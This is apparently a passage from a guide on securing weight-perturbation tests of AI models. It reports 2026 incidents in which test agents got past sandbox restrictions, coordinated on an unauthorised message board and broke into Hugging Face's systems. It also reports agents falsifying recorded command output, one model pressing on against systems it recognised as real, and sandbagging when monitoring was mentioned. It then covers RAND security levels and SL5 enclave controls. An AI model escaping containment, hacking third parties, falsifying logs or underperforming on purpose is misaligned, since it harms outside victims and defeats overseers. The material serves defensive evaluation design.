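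Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident dated from April, but the review began only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

Only six runs led to unauthorised access, about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a series of 500 runs would have a 2% chance of including one. A test without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the machine is isolated. The tester has to check the connection directly before loading the model, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have helped.

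The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That description fits the open connection better than it fits the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the system was real.

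A tester can rely even less on a noised copy to stop on its own, because the noise may damage whatever made the research model stop, or make the copy less responsive to its prompt. Instructions in the prompt are therefore a poor substitute for a disconnected machine.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July in which agents ran in sandboxes that developers had set up to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from copies of an unreleased research model. The sandboxes relied on a shared internal service, and the agents got past its restrictions. They reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

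Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and report on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board, and 700 joined the attack.

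An air gap around the whole test would have kept the agents off the internet, but they could still have communicated through the shared service. Noised copies that use tools should therefore share no writable storage. Keeping them apart also protects the results, because their scores would no longer be independent if one copy could read another's answers.

Logs need similar protection. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command. These were simple, easily noticed trials of the trick, but they show why a tester should keep hashes, seeds and scores where the tested model can't write.

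OpenAI also missed early signs. One of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI had not extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has since strengthened its network isolation, but METR's investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the evidence that they now work comes from OpenAI itself.

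Testers sometimes connect agents to the internet on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute did so in a cyber test to give agents the same tools as a real attacker, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a few runs, the agents used that access to act outside their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and around 1 October it resumed most of its testing with tighter internet controls and live monitoring.

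The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* warns against equating a misconfigured environment with a sandbox escape. It also argues that every test should record the software version and configuration, so that an evaluator who later finds a fault can tell which runs it affected. For an isolated weight test, the log in step 3 should therefore include the machine's network settings.

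### Guidance on protecting weights

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably withstand. The table lists some measures at each level that would affect a weight-perturbation test. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Relevant measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control and a log of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Monitoring of all copies of the weights |
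| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted software, and frequent comparison of systems with a known good configuration |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated weight storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for production use |

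RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts it consulted disagreed most about the higher security levels. Some thought limits on output speed were extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest level. It is a non-binding draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and government specialists. The draft keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated subnetworks inside a larger isolated network. All work that needs direct access to the weights, which would include adding noise to them, takes place in an enclave.

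Code must pass testing and receive a digital signature before it can run in an enclave. A noise program that accepts the seed and σ as settings might need this approval only once, instead of every time a tester rewrites it for a new experiment.

The draft also caps how fast data can leave an enclave. The next table shows the effect of an illustrative cap of one kilobyte per second. The figures are based on 500 noised copies of a 7-billion-weight model, 100 questions, 200 tokens per answer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

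| Exported data | Size | Time at 1 kilobyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| One score per noised model | 500 bytes | Half a second |
| All the answers | 40 megabytes | 11 hours |
| The weights | 14 gigabytes | 162 days |
| All the logits | 2.6 terabytes | 81 years |

As Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, an export cap protects the weights only if the weights are much larger than the results testers need to export. Exporting every logit would require a cap so high that a thief could take the weights in a fraction of the time needed to export the logits.

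The draft uses "air-gapped" in a looser sense than the strict definition. Enclaves exchange limited data with the surrounding network, and encrypted lines may connect that network's sites. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure such long-distance lines against a state attacker.

Both documents deal mainly with the threat from people who want to steal weights, not from models that misuse their tools. RAND covers only theft, and the draft standard leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later versions, although considerable overlap is expected. Guidance on test environments is newer. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published key practices for incidents during training and evaluation in mid-October 2026. The Australian government's cybersecurity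 website has also published *Securing AI testing environments*.

### What an air gap costs

A tester can produce a degradation curve with only the weights, a list of questions and a way to mark the answers, so an air gap does little to limit the test. It is more limiting when the model normally searches the web or installs software, because the tester has to replace live services with simulated ones, and the scores may misrepresent what the model could do with the real services. Anthropic calls for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

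An air gap also slows the work, because somebody has to carry every program, dataset and correction to the machine by hand. At SL5, RAND would forbid engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in a production system. OpenAI did not adopt a full air gap after the July incident, but it reports that strengthening its security came at significant cost and delayed its research.

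A model may also behave differently on an isolated machine because the setup looks like a test. Claude Mythos 5 took the real 2026 date on its machines as proof that the environment was staged. This could especially distort a test for sandbagging, since Mistral Large underperformed only when its prompt mentioned monitoring. Running the original and the noised copies on the same isolated machine keeps the comparison fair, but the original might still score lower there than in normal use. If the original is safe to run on an ordinary machine, the tester can measure this difference by asking it the same questions on both machines.
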